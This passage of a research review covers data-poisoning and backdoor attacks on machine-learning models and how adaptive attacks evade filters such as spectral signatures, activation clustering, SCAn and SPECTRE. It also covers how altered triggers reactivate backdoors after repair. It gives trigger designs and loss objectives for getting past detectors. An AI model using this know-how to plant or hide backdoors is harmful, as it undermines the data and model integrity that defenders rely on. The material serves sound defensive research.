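Here g is the gradient from the clean data, and ε₊ and ε₋ are the sizes of the two groups of poisoned points. The attacker looks for permitted locations x₊ and x₋ that bring the sum as close to zero as possible. The method is approximate because the attacker has to guess a good target beforehand, so the attacker tries dozens of these targets, called decoys, and keeps the best result.

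The decoy also helps the attacker get past the training-loss filter, whose scores depend on a model that the poison changes. If the attack works, that model will be close to the decoy. The attacker can therefore choose only poisoned points with a low loss under the decoy and expect the filter to keep them.

The **min-max attack** replaces the test loss with the loss on the combined training set. The defender minimizes this same loss, so the two-layer problem becomes a simpler one in which the attacker tries to raise a single quantity and the defender tries to lower it. The attacker repeatedly finds the permitted point that the current model fits worst, adds it to the poison, and updates the model. Steinhardt and colleagues used a basic version in 2017. The new version adds the decoy requirement because the training-loss filter removes points that a model fits badly.

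### What 3% poison did

The main tests used two text datasets. Enron has 4,137 training emails to classify as spam or non-spam, and IMDB has 25,000 film reviews to classify as positive or negative. The table gives the test error with 3% poisoned data, using whichever of the five filters allowed the least error.

| Attack | Enron error | IMDB error | Time to reach 17% error on Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
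| No poison | 2.9% | 11.9% | – |
| Influence | 18.3% | too slow to run | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27.8% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes |

So about 124 added emails raised the spam filter's error from 3% to 24%, and IMDB error rose from 12% to 29%.

The same filters limited the damage from earlier attacks. On Enron, the established gradient attack never raised error above 10%, and the basic min-max attack reached only 10.0% against the training-loss filter. A label-flipping attack added just two percentage points, even against the L2 filter alone. An error of 10% is still more than three times the original, but Koh and colleagues had already strengthened these attacks by forcing their points to stay within the region the filters allowed. The original gradient attack ignored the filters, which would have easily deleted its points. A defender who tested only against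 published attacks would have had good reason to trust the filters.

The L2 filter was essential, since without it an attacker can place points arbitrarily far away and change the model at will. The slab and training-loss filters each reduced the damage by a few percentage points. The influence attack would have done no better without the nearest-neighbor and SVD filters.

### Some data is hard to poison

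The attacks were much less effective on images. With 3% poison, the influence attack raised error from 1% to 8% on Dogfish, a set of dog and fish pictures, and barely changed it on handwritten 1s and 7s from MNIST. On a version of MNIST with all ten digits, the min-max attack raised error from 7.5% to 13.7%.

Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, found a similar gap between datasets when no filter was used. They ran the three attacks and a fourth, again with 3% poison. Error rose by more than 30 percentage points on Enron, about 9 on Dogfish, and less than 4 on the handwritten 1s and 7s. They proved that a linear model can resist poisoning when the classes are far apart, each class varies little, and the set of permitted poisoned points is small. A filter mainly shrinks that set. A test on the 1s and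 7s can therefore make a filter look better than it is, because the attacks do little damage to this data even without one.

Suya and colleagues also criticize the 2017 and 2018 evaluations for generating some invalid poisoned points. Their own tests still found Enron very easy to poison, so the main conclusion probably stands. But they ran those tests without filters, so they did not check the 24% figure.

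### What the 2017 guarantee covered

The three researchers who broke these filters had earlier tried to prove that some of them work. In 2017, they calculated an upper bound on the damage an attacker can do when the defender uses the L2 and slab filters.

The calculation starts from a fixed permitted region F. Let L(θ) be the average loss on the clean training data, and leave out the penalty on large weights. For any poison inside F, and for any model θ the defender might have chosen instead of θ̂:

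L(θ̂) ≤ L(θ̂) + ε · (average loss of θ̂ on the poison) ≤ L(θ) + ε · max ℓ(θ; x, y), over all (x, y) in F

The left inequality holds because losses are never negative. The right one holds because θ̂ has the lowest combined loss of all models, and no permitted point can have a loss above the maximum. The right-hand side does not depend on the particular attack, so minimizing it over θ gives one upper bound that holds for every attack inside F. If the clean training data represents the test data well, the same bound approximately limits the test loss.

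For small amounts of poison, the ceiling was low on Dogfish and the handwritten 1s and 7s, but on Enron and IMDB it was too high to guarantee anything. The 2018 attacks did the most damage on Enron and IMDB, so they did not contradict the guarantee.

The proof holds only if F stays the same whatever the attacker does. It would if the defender computed the class centers from data known to be clean. A real defender computes them from a mixture of clean and poisoned data, so the attacker can move the centers and let in points that the calculation had ruled out. Steinhardt and colleagues did this themselves with 30% poison, moving the centers until the slab filter stopped working and raising error on the 1s and 7s by 39 percentage points.

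Koh and colleagues measured the same effect with their influence attack, also on the 1s and 7s with 30% poison. The attack added 1.1 percentage points of error when it treated the region as fixed, and 7.5 points when it accounted for how the poison moved the region. With 3% poison the centers hardly move, so the ceiling calculated for a fixed region is still a reasonable estimate for a filter fitted to poisoned data, but it is no longer proven to hold.

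### How far the result reaches

These filters count as broken defenses on Enron and IMDB. The attacker only added data, kept it to a small share of the training set, and designed it to get past the filters. The case is less clear-cut than that of the broken adversarial-example defenses, because most of these filters are generic methods that came without a precise claim to test.

The attacker in these experiments knows the clean training data, the test set and the defender's training procedure. Koh and colleagues argue that defenders should plan for this worst case. When the defender used a different loss function or a cruder optimizer than the attacker expected, the attacks still worked against four of the filters, but the training-loss filter reduced the damage considerably. Koh and colleagues did not test an attacker who has to guess what the clean data looks like, which is probably the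 more common situation.

All the models were linear, and the attacks rely on the defender finding the single best set of weights. Training a neural network isn't guaranteed to find such a set, and poison that works on one training run may fail on another with a different random seed. Optimizing poison for neural networks also takes far more computation. The experiments therefore don't show whether filters that use a neural network's inner layers would fail in the same way.

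A person might also catch poisoned emails that the filters missed, because each one in these experiments is a list of word counts that may not match any grammatical text. But the defenses were meant for datasets too large for anyone to read.

Koh and colleagues doubt that a better outlier detector would solve the problem, because for many kinds of data an attacker can choose points that are individually plausible but together shift the average. They attribute part of the weakness to the training method. If a learner could directly minimize its number of mistakes, an attacker with a share ε of the data could add at most ε/(1 − ε) to the error on the training set, or 3.1 percentage points for a 3% share. Practical learners minimize a substitute such as the SVM's loss, which has no upper limit, so a few badly fitted points can outweigh many ordinary ones.

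A defense can also compare new data with a small set of examples known to be clean. The outlier filter from early 2018 works this way. Clustering poisoned points together does not help an attacker evade it, because it measures distances only to the trusted examples. This makes the trusted set the attacker's best target. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a method for cleaning poisoned data, cites tests of five defenses that rely on a trusted set. All five failed when less than 1% of that set was poisoned.

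### The same weakness in regression

Eight years later, *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* applied a similar idea to regression, for example to predicting the interest rate on a loan. It tested three defenses:

- TRIM repeatedly picks the subset of training points that the model fits best and trains on that subset.
- Huber regression gives large errors less weight than ordinary regression does.
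- SEVER deletes points whose gradients stand out. Koh and colleagues had mentioned it in 2018 as a promising method that someone should try to attack.

The attacker chooses poison to maximize

α · (the model's error on validation data) − (1 − α) · R

where R is the risk of detection and α sets the balance. Suppose σ is the typical distance between clean points and the clean regression line. For a single poisoned point at distance d from the line, R is proportional to (d − σ)²(d + σ)², which is zero when d is σ on either side. A low α therefore draws the poison to where ordinary noisy data would lie. At α = 1 the attacker ignores detection.

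At α = 0.1, most of the defenses made the model perform worse than it did with no defense. In an artificial example with a single input variable, TRIM deleted several genuine points and none of the poisoned ones. TRIM treats the points the model fits worst as poisoned, but as the amount of poison grows, the regression line moves toward it, and eventually the clean points have the larger errors. In another artificial example, TRIM began to miss poisoned points at around 24% poison, even though it had been given their exact number.

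This repeats part of the 2018 pattern. Earlier regression attacks were designed only for maximum damage, which made the poison easy to spot. Defenses that worked against them failed once the poison stayed close to the clean data. However, the attack is not strictly adaptive, because the attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defense. It also uses far more poison, up to 45% of the training set. The paper argues that this is realistic for sensor data, where one flaw may affect every device from the same supplier.

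The settings may also exaggerate how badly the defenses did. Defenses that need a preset deletion rate were set to reject 40% of the training points, however much poison there was. When there was little poison, most of the deleted points must have been clean. At α = 0.1 the attack does limited damage, so losing that much good data could easily do more harm than the poison would have.

The paper also proposes its own defense, BayesClean, which fits a Bayesian regression model and deletes points that lie too far from the model's prediction relative to its estimated uncertainty. BayesClean did better than most of the other defenses once poison exceeded 20–30% of the data. But the paper tested it only against the same stealthy attack, which was not designed with BayesClean in mind. Poison increases the model's uncertainty, which widens the range of points BayesClean accepts, and an attacker who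 knew this might be able to exploit it.

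## Looking for clusters inside the network

The filters that Koh and colleagues broke compared raw inputs, such as the word counts of emails. In a neural network, a filter can compare latent representations instead. Training tends to separate poisoned from clean examples in these representations, even when the raw inputs overlap. Four well-known filters rely on this separation. Each searches the representations of every class for an anomalous group and deletes those examples before the defender trains the final network.

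### Why poisoned examples stand apart

Suppose an attacker stamps a small square on pictures of trucks and labels them "deer". A network trained on this data learns to answer "deer" both for real deer and for trucks with the square. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, argued that the network reaches this answer for different reasons in the two cases, and that the difference should be visible in its inner layers. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, offered the related explanation that training amplifies the signal from the square because it predicts the label so well.

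An experiment in *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) supports both explanations. The researchers stamped a trigger on 200 pictures of one kind of traffic sign, 0.5% of the training set, and relabeled them. The trained model then assigned 54.6% of stamped pictures from all classes to the attacker's class, although the trigger had appeared on only one kind of sign in the training set. It did the same with 98.7% of stamped images that belonged to no class. The network had apparently learned to recognize the trigger separately from the image underneath it.

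Chen and colleagues tried to sort handwritten digits into poisoned and clean groups by their pixels and got 58.6% of them right. The same procedure got 99.97% right when it used the output of the network's last hidden layer instead.

### Two filters from 2018

Tran and colleagues' filter, called spectral signatures, scores each example by its distance from the class average along a single direction. Let R(x) be the latent representation of an example x, R̄ the average over its class, and v the direction in which the class varies most. The score is

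τ(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

A defender who expects at most 500 poisoned images deletes the 750 highest-scoring images in every class, because the defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose. On CIFAR-10 this removes 15% of the training data.

The method works if v points from the clean images toward the poisoned ones. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class and Δ the distance between the centers of the two groups. The gap adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line that joins the centers. If this is large compared with the natural variation, v falls close to that line. Tran and colleagues proved that v separates the groups almost completely whenever

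Δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of each group in any direction. With 500 poisoned images among 5,500, the centers have to be about 8σ apart to meet this condition. With 150 among 5,150, they have to be more than 14σ apart, so the guarantee is harder to meet when the attacker uses less poison.

Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000. The trigger was a single colored pixel, an X shape, or an L shape. Without the filter, most of the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. After filtering and retraining, the success rate usually fell to within one percentage point of the rate for a model trained on clean data.

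Chen and colleagues' method, activation clustering, compresses each representation to ten numbers and splits every class into two clusters with a standard algorithm. The algorithm produces two clusters even in a clean class, so the defender has to decide whether either is suspicious. Their relative size is one clue, because clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while classes with 15% poison usually split 85 to 15. Chen and colleagues got better results from a slower check. The defender trains a new network without one of the clusters, then uses it to classify the images left out. If it classifies most of the images labeled "deer" as trucks, they are probably trucks that the attacker stamped and mislabeled.

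The method made no mistakes on a set of traffic signs or on film reviews in which the trigger was the made-up word "travelerthehorse". A filter might mistake natural subgroups within a class for poison, so both teams tested for this by merging classes, such as cats and dogs into "pets". Both filters still found nearly all the poison.

Both papers assume an attacker who can tamper only with the training data. Tran and colleagues let the attacker know the network's design and the training algorithm, but not run the training. Chen and colleagues rule out any control over the training process or the final model. Neither team tested an attack designed to evade its filter, although Chen and colleagues discussed what one would involve. The attacker would have to make stamped trucks resemble deer in the network's latent representation. Adjusting the pixels of each poisoned image might achieve this,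 but the effect would probably not carry over to new images, and the attacker would lose the convenience of a simple sticker. Chen and colleagues saw "no obvious way to circumvent the defense" under their assumptions and called for more work on the question.

### An attacker who trains the model

In *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, Tan and Shokri (2019) tested an attacker who controls training and penalizes the network for separating poisoned images from clean ones.

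They split the network into two parts. H computes the latent representation, and C turns it into a class, so the full model is f(x) = C(H(x)). They then added a discriminator D, a small network with three layers, which takes H(x) and guesses whether the image carries the trigger. Let B(x) be 1 for images with the trigger and 0 for the rest. The discriminator trains to reduce its own error, L_D(D(H(x)), B(x)). Meanwhile the main model trains to minimize

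L(f(x), y) − λ · L_D(D(H(x)), B(x))

The first term is the usual classification loss, where y is the label the attacker wants. The minus sign lowers the model's loss when the discriminator guesses badly, and λ, set between 10 and 50, controls how much this counts. The two networks train against each other until the discriminator can find little difference between the groups, which leaves little for a clustering algorithm to detect.

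The main test used VGG, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, with a white square on 5% of the training images as the trigger. These are the attack success rates after each defense:

| Defense | Ordinary backdoor | Adaptive backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 1.5% | 97.3% |
| Activation clustering | 1.9% | 96.2% |

Spectral signatures missed 54 of 2,241 poisoned images when the backdoor was ordinary and 1,050 when it was adaptive. For activation clustering, Tan and Shokri always deleted the cluster with the larger share of poison, which helped the defender. With a second network and GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, the adaptive backdoor still succeeded at least 74% of the time after either filter.

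Tan and Shokri also tested the pruning step from a defense called Neural Cleanse, which switches off the neurons that respond most differently to triggered and clean images. Pruning removed the ordinary backdoor from the CIFAR-10 model with almost no loss of accuracy. Removing the adaptive backdoor reduced accuracy to about 20%, compared with 10% for random guessing. However, pruning had already failed against the ordinary backdoor in two of the four combinations of network and dataset, and they left those two out of the comparison.

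Both filters were designed for attackers who do not train the network, so these defeats are outside their scope. The experiment is also odd in that the defender has the data and can train a network on it, but computes the representations with the attacker's network. If the defender had trained a fresh network on the same images, as Tran and colleagues' procedure specifies, the attacker's extra loss term would have had no effect. The poison was an ordinary white square, so the filters should then have done about as well as they did against the ordinary backdoor.

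The result still matters to anyone who receives a finished model. Chen and colleagues mentioned people who deploy models trained by others, although their threat model excluded that case. Tan and Shokri also showed that a network can carry a working backdoor without separating poisoned inputs from clean ones internally, but they did not show that poisoned data alone could produce such a network.

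### A trigger that works on only one class

Tang and colleagues partly answered that question with an attack called TaCT. In the truck example, the attacker stamps some trucks and labels them "deer" as before, but also adds stamped cats labeled "cat" and stamped ships labeled "ship". These "cover" images teach the network to predict "deer" only when the square appears with the features of a truck, so the representation of a stamped truck no longer depends mainly on the square.

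The trigger no longer works reliably on images from every class, but the attack needs few cover images. On GTSRB, mislabeled images made up 2% of the training set and cover images 0.1%. The trigger worked on 97% of signs from the chosen source class and 12.1% of signs from other classes.

Activation clustering did badly against TaCT. When Tang and colleagues set it to catch 95% of the poisoned classes, it also flagged 77.5% of the clean classes on GTSRB and 21.1% on CIFAR-10. Against ordinary backdoors, it had flagged no clean classes at the same setting. Their test measured only detection, but Qi and colleagues later ran TaCT on CIFAR-10 and found it still succeeded 65.2% of the time after activation clustering and retraining. This makes activation clustering a broken defense. TaCT's designers knew how the defense worked and altered only data, as Chen and colleagues had assumed an attacker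 could.

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) presents a clean-label attack that also got past spectral signatures, though it was not tailored to that defense. The paper ran the filter on the class that contained the poison and had it pick out 135 images from a set of 800 that included 100 poisoned ones. A random pick would have caught about 17 of the poisoned images. For most pairs of classes the filter caught none, and in the best case it caught almost half.

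Tang and colleagues published a new filter alongside their attack. SCAn, short for statistical contamination analyzer, compares each class with the others instead of examining it in isolation. It assumes that a representation r is the sum of two parts:

r = μ + e

Here μ is fixed for each class, and e is variation, such as lighting or pose. SCAn assumes that e follows the same distribution in every class, and estimates its covariance S from a small set of clean images. A poisoned class should then look like a mixture of two groups, with centers μ₁ and μ₂ but the same spread. For each class SCAn computes

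J = Σ [(r − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μ) − (r − μⱼ)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μⱼ)]

where μⱼ is the center of the group to which SCAn assigns r. J measures how much better two centers fit the class than one. Two centers nearly always fit somewhat better, so SCAn flags a class only if its J is far above the median of all classes. Against TaCT on GTSRB, it caught 95% of the poisoned classes while flagging 0.15% of the clean ones.

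Tang and colleagues also tried to break SCAn. An attacker who knew S might use it to design a trigger, so they tested whether S could be estimated from a substitute network. They trained 100 networks on the same data with different random starting weights, and the estimates of S differed from each other by about as much as their own size, too much for an attacker to rely on one. They also searched for a trigger that would lower J. Each step adjusted the trigger's pixels, poisoned the data, retrained the network and ran SCAn again. After 10,000 steps and a month on two graphics processors, J had not meaningfully fallen.

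That is a more serious attempt than most defense papers make, but the search changed only the trigger's appearance. The attack that later defeated SCAn changed the labeling scheme, which determines which stamped images get which labels.

### Finding smaller amounts of poison

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) tested how well the spectral signatures filter works when few images are poisoned, using the one-pixel trigger on a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 images. With 512 or more poisoned images, the filter removed the backdoor completely. With fewer than about 64, the attack itself did not work. With 64 to 256, the attack worked and the filter failed. It deleted clean images instead, and the backdoor ended up stronger than it would have been with no defense.

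For example, suppose clean representations have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction, perhaps because of differences in background, and 1 in another. The attacker adds 2.5% poison that sits 5 units away in the second direction. By the formula above, this raises the variance there from 1 to about 1.6, still far below the variance of 100 in the first direction. The filter therefore uses the first direction, where the poisoned images look ordinary.

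SPECTRE first rescales the data so that clean images vary equally in every direction, a step called whitening. In the example, the clean variance becomes 1 in both directions, and the poison raises the overall variance in the second to 1.6, which makes that direction stand out. But if the defender computed the rescaling from all the data, including the poison, every variance would be exactly 1. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimator, which is designed to recover the mean and covariance of the clean majority even when some points are corrupt. Such estimators need a lot of data. CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 images per class, while the representations in these tests had 4,096 dimensions, so SPECTRE first reduces each class's representations to a few main directions.

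It then gives each rescaled representation h a score:

τ = hᵀQh / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ − I) / (‖Σ‖ − 1))

Σ is the covariance of the rescaled data, I is the identity matrix, and Tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries. With α = 0, every direction counts equally. As α grows, the directions with the most variance count for more, until only the top one matters. Hayase and colleagues used α = 4, which helps if the attacker uses several triggers, because the poison then spreads over several directions. In one test with two triggers and 250 poisoned images, 97 of them remained after filtering with a score based only on the top direction, 69 with a score that treated all directions equally, and 30 with α = 4.

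### Hiding with data alone

As of 2021, a data-only attacker had no published method for evading all four filters. Qi and colleagues then introduced two, Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch, which extend the idea of cover images and make three changes to an ordinary backdoor attack.

- **Correctly labeled trigger images.** The attacker stamps images chosen at random from all classes, gives some of them the target label, and leaves the correct labels on the others. No simple rule about the trigger fits all of these images. The network has to use the rest of each picture as well, so its representations mix the trigger with ordinary features.
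- **Weaker triggers in training.** The correctly labeled images also weaken the backdoor. To compensate, the attacker puts a faint or partial trigger on the training images and uses the full trigger at test time.
- **Varied triggers.** Different training images carry different versions of the trigger, so that their representations scatter instead of forming one tight cluster.

Adaptive-Blend uses a picture of Hello Kitty as its trigger. The attacker cuts it into 16 pieces and blends a random half of them into each training image at 15% opacity. At test time the attacker blends in the whole picture at 20%. Adaptive-Patch uses four small patches. Each training image gets one partly transparent patch, and each test image gets two opaque ones.

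Qi and colleagues' two attacks avoid the difficulty that Chen and colleagues had described. Chen and colleagues expected the attacker to adjust individual images until they matched the target class in a network the attacker could not control. Neither attack requires this, or a copy of the victim's network. The attacker edits some pictures and chooses their labels, and the victim's own training mixes the network's representations of the poisoned images with those of clean ones.

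Qi and colleagues ran both attacks and six older ones against the four filters on CIFAR-10, with 150 mislabeled images each time. Adaptive-Blend also added 150 correctly labeled images containing the trigger, and Adaptive-Patch added 300, so the two attacks altered 0.6% and 0.9% of the training set. In the table, the first number under each filter is the percentage of mislabeled images it removed, and the second is the attack success rate after retraining. All figures are averages over three runs.

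| Attack | No defense | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (small patch) | 99.9 | 98.0 / 1.3 | 100 / 1.1 | 99.1 / 1.0 | 100 / 0.8 |
| Blend (faint picture) | 89.0 | 53.8 / 58.6 | 0 / 87.8 | 0 / 87.8 | 96.4 / 5.7 |
| ISSBA (trigger varies by image) | 95.3 | 63.5 / 1.1 | 0 / 95.3 | 91.8 / 0.9 | 100 / 1.0 |
| Dynamic (trigger varies by image) | 97.5 | 87.8 / 72.4 | 30.6 / 69.7 | 62.9 / 46.3 | 99.8 / 7.7 |
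| Clean-label | 93.6 | 94.4 / 40.8 | 33.3 / 62.2 | 66.7 / 32.9 | 100 / 1.6 |
| TaCT | 96.5 | 62.9 / 96.4 | 33.1 / 65.2 | 100 / 0.5 | 100 / 1.7 |
| Adaptive-Blend | 76.5 | 13.3 / 62.0 | 0 / 76.0 | 0 / 78.2 | 6.9 / 69.0 |
| Adaptive-Patch | 97.5 | 10.0 / 93.1 | 0 / 97.5 | 0 / 97.5 | 0 / 94.8 |

SPECTRE removed between 96% and 100% of the poison from each of the older attacks, and none of those attacks succeeded more than 8% of the time afterwards. It removed 6.9% of Adaptive-Blend's poison and none of Adaptive-Patch's. After retraining, Adaptive-Blend still succeeded 69.0% of the time and Adaptive-Patch 94.8%.

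SPECTRE is therefore broken on this dataset. Hayase and colleagues presented it as a defense against backdoor attacks in general and adopted Tran and colleagues' threat model, in which the attacker knows the network design and the training method. Qi and colleagues used less knowledge than that model allowed.

All three changes to the attack contributed to its success. Without the correctly labeled images, SPECTRE removed 67.3% of Adaptive-Blend's poison, and the attack's success rate after retraining fell to 9.1%. With those images but a single, unweakened trigger, the attack succeeded only 52.1% of the time before any defense and 32.5% after SPECTRE. Adding correctly labeled trigger images also helped an older attack that spreads its trigger over several separate pixels. Its success rate after SPECTRE rose from 2.4% to 62.5%.

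### Failures that needed no new attack

A less publicized result in the table is that three of the filters did badly even against the older attacks. By Qi and colleagues' cutoff of 20% attack success, activation clustering failed against five of the six older attacks, spectral signatures against four and SCAn against three. Only SPECTRE succeeded against all six.

Apart from TaCT, which targeted activation clustering among other defenses, most of these results are re-evaluations in which the defenses failed. They probably failed partly because there was so little poison. Tran and colleagues had tested with 250 or 500 poisoned images in a class, and Chen and colleagues with at least 10% of the class poisoned. When Qi and colleagues used 300 poisoned images in total, SCAn removed at least 94% of the mislabeled images from every older attack. Activation clustering also improved against most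 of those attacks, but it still found nothing against ISSBA.

The low scores for activation clustering may also be partly due to how Qi and colleagues ran it. They deleted any cluster that held less than 35% of its class, instead of using the slower retraining check that Chen and colleagues had recommended. A better rule for choosing which cluster to delete might have raised some of the scores against older attacks, but it would not help much when both clusters contain a mix of poisoned and clean images.

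SPECTRE did worse on other data. On GTSRB it removed all of the BadNets poison but none of the poison from Blend, Dynamic or TaCT. It also removed none from the adaptive attacks, but this is little evidence that their new techniques helped, since those three ordinary attacks did equally well. Results on a set of larger photographs in ten classes are stronger evidence, because there SPECTRE removed all the poison from two ordinary attacks and none from the adaptive ones.

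### How much room the attacker has

The adaptive attacks work only within a certain range of poisoning rates. With 50 mislabeled images, Adaptive-Blend succeeded just 18.1% of the time even without a defense, and with 100 it succeeded 58.2% of the time. Adaptive-Patch needs fewer mislabeled images, and succeeded 75.1% of the time with 50. As the number approaches 1,000, the filters start to find the poison again, because the trigger appears so often that the network learns a strong signal for it. For Adaptive-Blend, SPECTRE's removal rate stayed below 30% up to about 200 mislabeled images.

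This does little to help a defender, because the attacker chooses how much poison to add. It could matter for someone who uploads pictures to the web without knowing how many will end up in a dataset or how large that dataset will be.

Making the attack harder to detect also makes it weaker. As Qi and colleagues raised the number of correctly labeled images in Adaptive-Blend from 0 to 450, SPECTRE's removal rate fell from 67.3% to zero, but the attack's success rate without a defense also fell, from 89.0% to 56.5%.

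Nor do the attacks erase the difference between poisoned and clean images. Qi and colleagues measured it with the silhouette score, which compares an example's average distance to its own group, a, with its average distance to the other group, b:

(b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 0 means that the groups overlap, and a score near 1 means that they are far apart. The older attacks scored between 0.26 and 0.47, while Adaptive-Blend scored 0.11 and Adaptive-Patch 0.09. Qi and colleagues also fitted an "oracle" separating line using labels for which images were poisoned, and it still partly separated the groups. A real defender doesn't have these labels, but a better filter might be able to use the information that remains in the representations. Tan and Shokri's attacker, who controls training, can come closer to removing that information.

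### Have later filters caught up?

Researchers kept developing defenses that separate poisoned from clean representations. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *PiDAn*, assume that the two lie in different linear subspaces, even when they do not form distinct clusters. Their filter detected more than 90% of poisoned classes and 95% of poisoned examples in tests that included TaCT and hidden triggers. The tests did not cover Qi and colleagues' attacks, which came out shortly after PiDAn. Spectral signatures also remain in use, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies them to models trained on program code.

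Papers on filters designed since 2022 use Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch as standard tests. A filter that catches both fixes a real weakness in earlier filters, but it may still fail against an attacker who knows how it works. The two attacks were designed to evade four earlier filters. Against a new filter they are fixed attacks, like the simple pixel triggers that Tran and colleagues used in 2018. SPECTRE had an almost perfect record against six fixed attacks before someone designed one to evade it.

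Defenders can also use methods that don't depend on poisoned and clean samples forming separate clusters. Qi and colleagues list one of their own, a detector that actively intervenes in training. They also tested several existing methods, including neural attention distillation, which uses a set of clean images to repair the model after training. It cut Adaptive-Blend's success rate to 9.5% and Adaptive-Patch's to 19.5%, but it also lowered accuracy on clean images by about ten percentage points.

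## Repairing a backdoored model

Neural attention distillation, which weakened both of Qi and colleagues' attacks, is one of many methods for removing a backdoor from a trained model. The defender has the model's weights and usually some clean images, often 1% to 5% as many as were in the training set, but does not know the trigger or the attacker's chosen class.

Researchers who propose these methods generally count a repair as successful if the original trigger stops working and clean accuracy hardly falls. But a backdoor attacker also controls the input at test time and can use a different trigger.

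### Ways to repair a model

The simplest repair is fine-tuning, in which the defender trains the model a little longer on clean images. Those images never contain the trigger, so the extra training may leave the model's response to it intact. When Xu and Koffas (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, fine-tuned a model that had a faint Hello Kitty picture as its trigger, the attack still succeeded 99.6% of the time. Several methods therefore add pressure:

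- FT-SAM relies on the observation that backdoor-related neurons tend to have unusually large weights. It fine-tunes with an optimizer that shrinks those outliers.
- i-BAU looks for a small change to the images that makes the model err, trains the model to classify the changed images correctly, and repeats.
- SAU does much the same, but concentrates on changes that fool both the original model and the partly repaired one.
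- FST resets the model's final layer and pushes it away from its old values during fine-tuning.

Pruning repairs a model by removing neurons. Fine-Pruning removes those that are mostly inactive on clean images, then fine-tunes the remaining network. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) adds worst-case noise to the weights to find the neurons that carry the backdoor, then removes them. Channel Lipschitzness-based pruning (CLP) uses no data. It calculates from the weights how strongly each channel (a group of neurons that share weights) could react to a change in its input, and removes the most sensitive channels.

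Distillation trains one network to imitate another. In neural attention distillation (NAD), the defender fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored model on clean images, then trains the original to match the copy's inner-layer activity.

Unlearning tries to remove the model's association between the trigger and the attacker's chosen class. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign every image to that class. If one class needs a far smaller pattern than the others, that pattern is probably close to the trigger, and the defender can add it to correctly labeled images and fine-tune the model on them. BTI-DBF, a newer method, also starts by reconstructing a trigger. Other unlearning methods need a list of the poisoned training examples.

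### Altering the trigger

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, tested six repairs. Wu had helped to invent two of them, FT-SAM and SAU, and Zhu had worked on FT-SAM. They first tried to measure how much of a backdoor survives repair, in three steps:

1. In each layer of the backdoored model, find the neurons whose output changes most when the trigger appears.
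2. Show triggered images to the backdoored model A, the repaired model D and a clean model C. Measure how closely those neurons in D, and in C, resemble the ones in A. The measure S equals 1 when the responses match.
3. Average this ratio over all layers:

(S(D, A) − S(C, A)) / (1 − S(C, A))

The backdoor existence coefficient is 0 for the clean model and 1 for the backdoored one. If the repaired model's similarity to the backdoored model were 0.9 in every layer and the clean model's were 0.4, the repaired model's coefficient would be (0.9 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.83. The coefficient stayed high in many repaired models that no longer responded to the original trigger. It was especially high for models repaired with FST and lower for those repaired with SAU, FT-SAM and i-BAU.

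Some of this resemblance may be unrelated to the backdoor. A repaired model is a modified copy of the backdoored one, so its neurons mostly keep their old functions, whereas a neuron in the same position in a separately trained clean model may have a different one. For most attacks, though, the coefficient correlated strongly with the success of the next experiment, which is better evidence that it measures something relevant.

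In that experiment the attacker adds a small pattern Δ to the trigger, the same one for every image, and chooses it to minimize

L(f(x + Δ), t) − λ log(1 − p)

over a set of triggered images x. L is the usual classification loss for the attacker's class t, and p is the probability the model assigns to the strongest rival class. With full access to the repaired weights, projected gradient descent solves this directly. With queries only, the attacker changes square blocks of Δ at random and keeps the changes that help, using the scores the model returns and up to 10,000 queries per image. In the transfer version the attacker repairs some models at home with other methods, finds a Δ that works on those, and applies it to the real target.

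The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10, averaged over seven backdoor attacks. Before any repair the average was 98.3%.

| Repair | Original trigger | Altered, full access | Altered, queries only | Altered, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57.2% | 97.6% | 71.6% | 99.2% |
| NAD | 29.0% | 97.2% | 54.0% | 99.5% |
| i-BAU | 6.8% | 84.8% | 60.3% | 85.2% |
| FT-SAM | 4.4% | 96.0% | 75.1% | see below |
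| SAU | 2.1% | 91.5% | 43.2% | 80.6% |
| FST | 2.4% | 96.5% | 55.3% | 70.3% |

The published transfer results for FT-SAM are identical to the full-access results for i-BAU for all seven attacks. This is presumably a copying error, so the true figures are unknown. The Neural Cleanse row should also be interpreted carefully, because that method left four of the seven backdoors exactly as strong as before.

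Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. After a repair called CleanCLIP, the original triggers worked 26.8% of the time. Altered triggers worked 80.5% of the time when the attacker had full access to the repaired model, and 70.2% when the attacker developed them on a different model.

### Backdoor or ordinary adversarial example?

An attacker who may adjust an image's pixels can usually fool even a model that never had a backdoor. The full-access and query attacks allowed Δ to reach 0.05 per pixel, more than the 0.031 that researchers usually allow on CIFAR-10. So a high success rate for altered triggers does not by itself show that any backdoor survived.

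Zhu and colleagues ran the necessary control by attacking clean models in the same way:

| Dataset and network | Full access: clean | Full access: repaired | Queries: clean | Queries: repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 85.0% | 93.9% | 57.0% | 59.9% |
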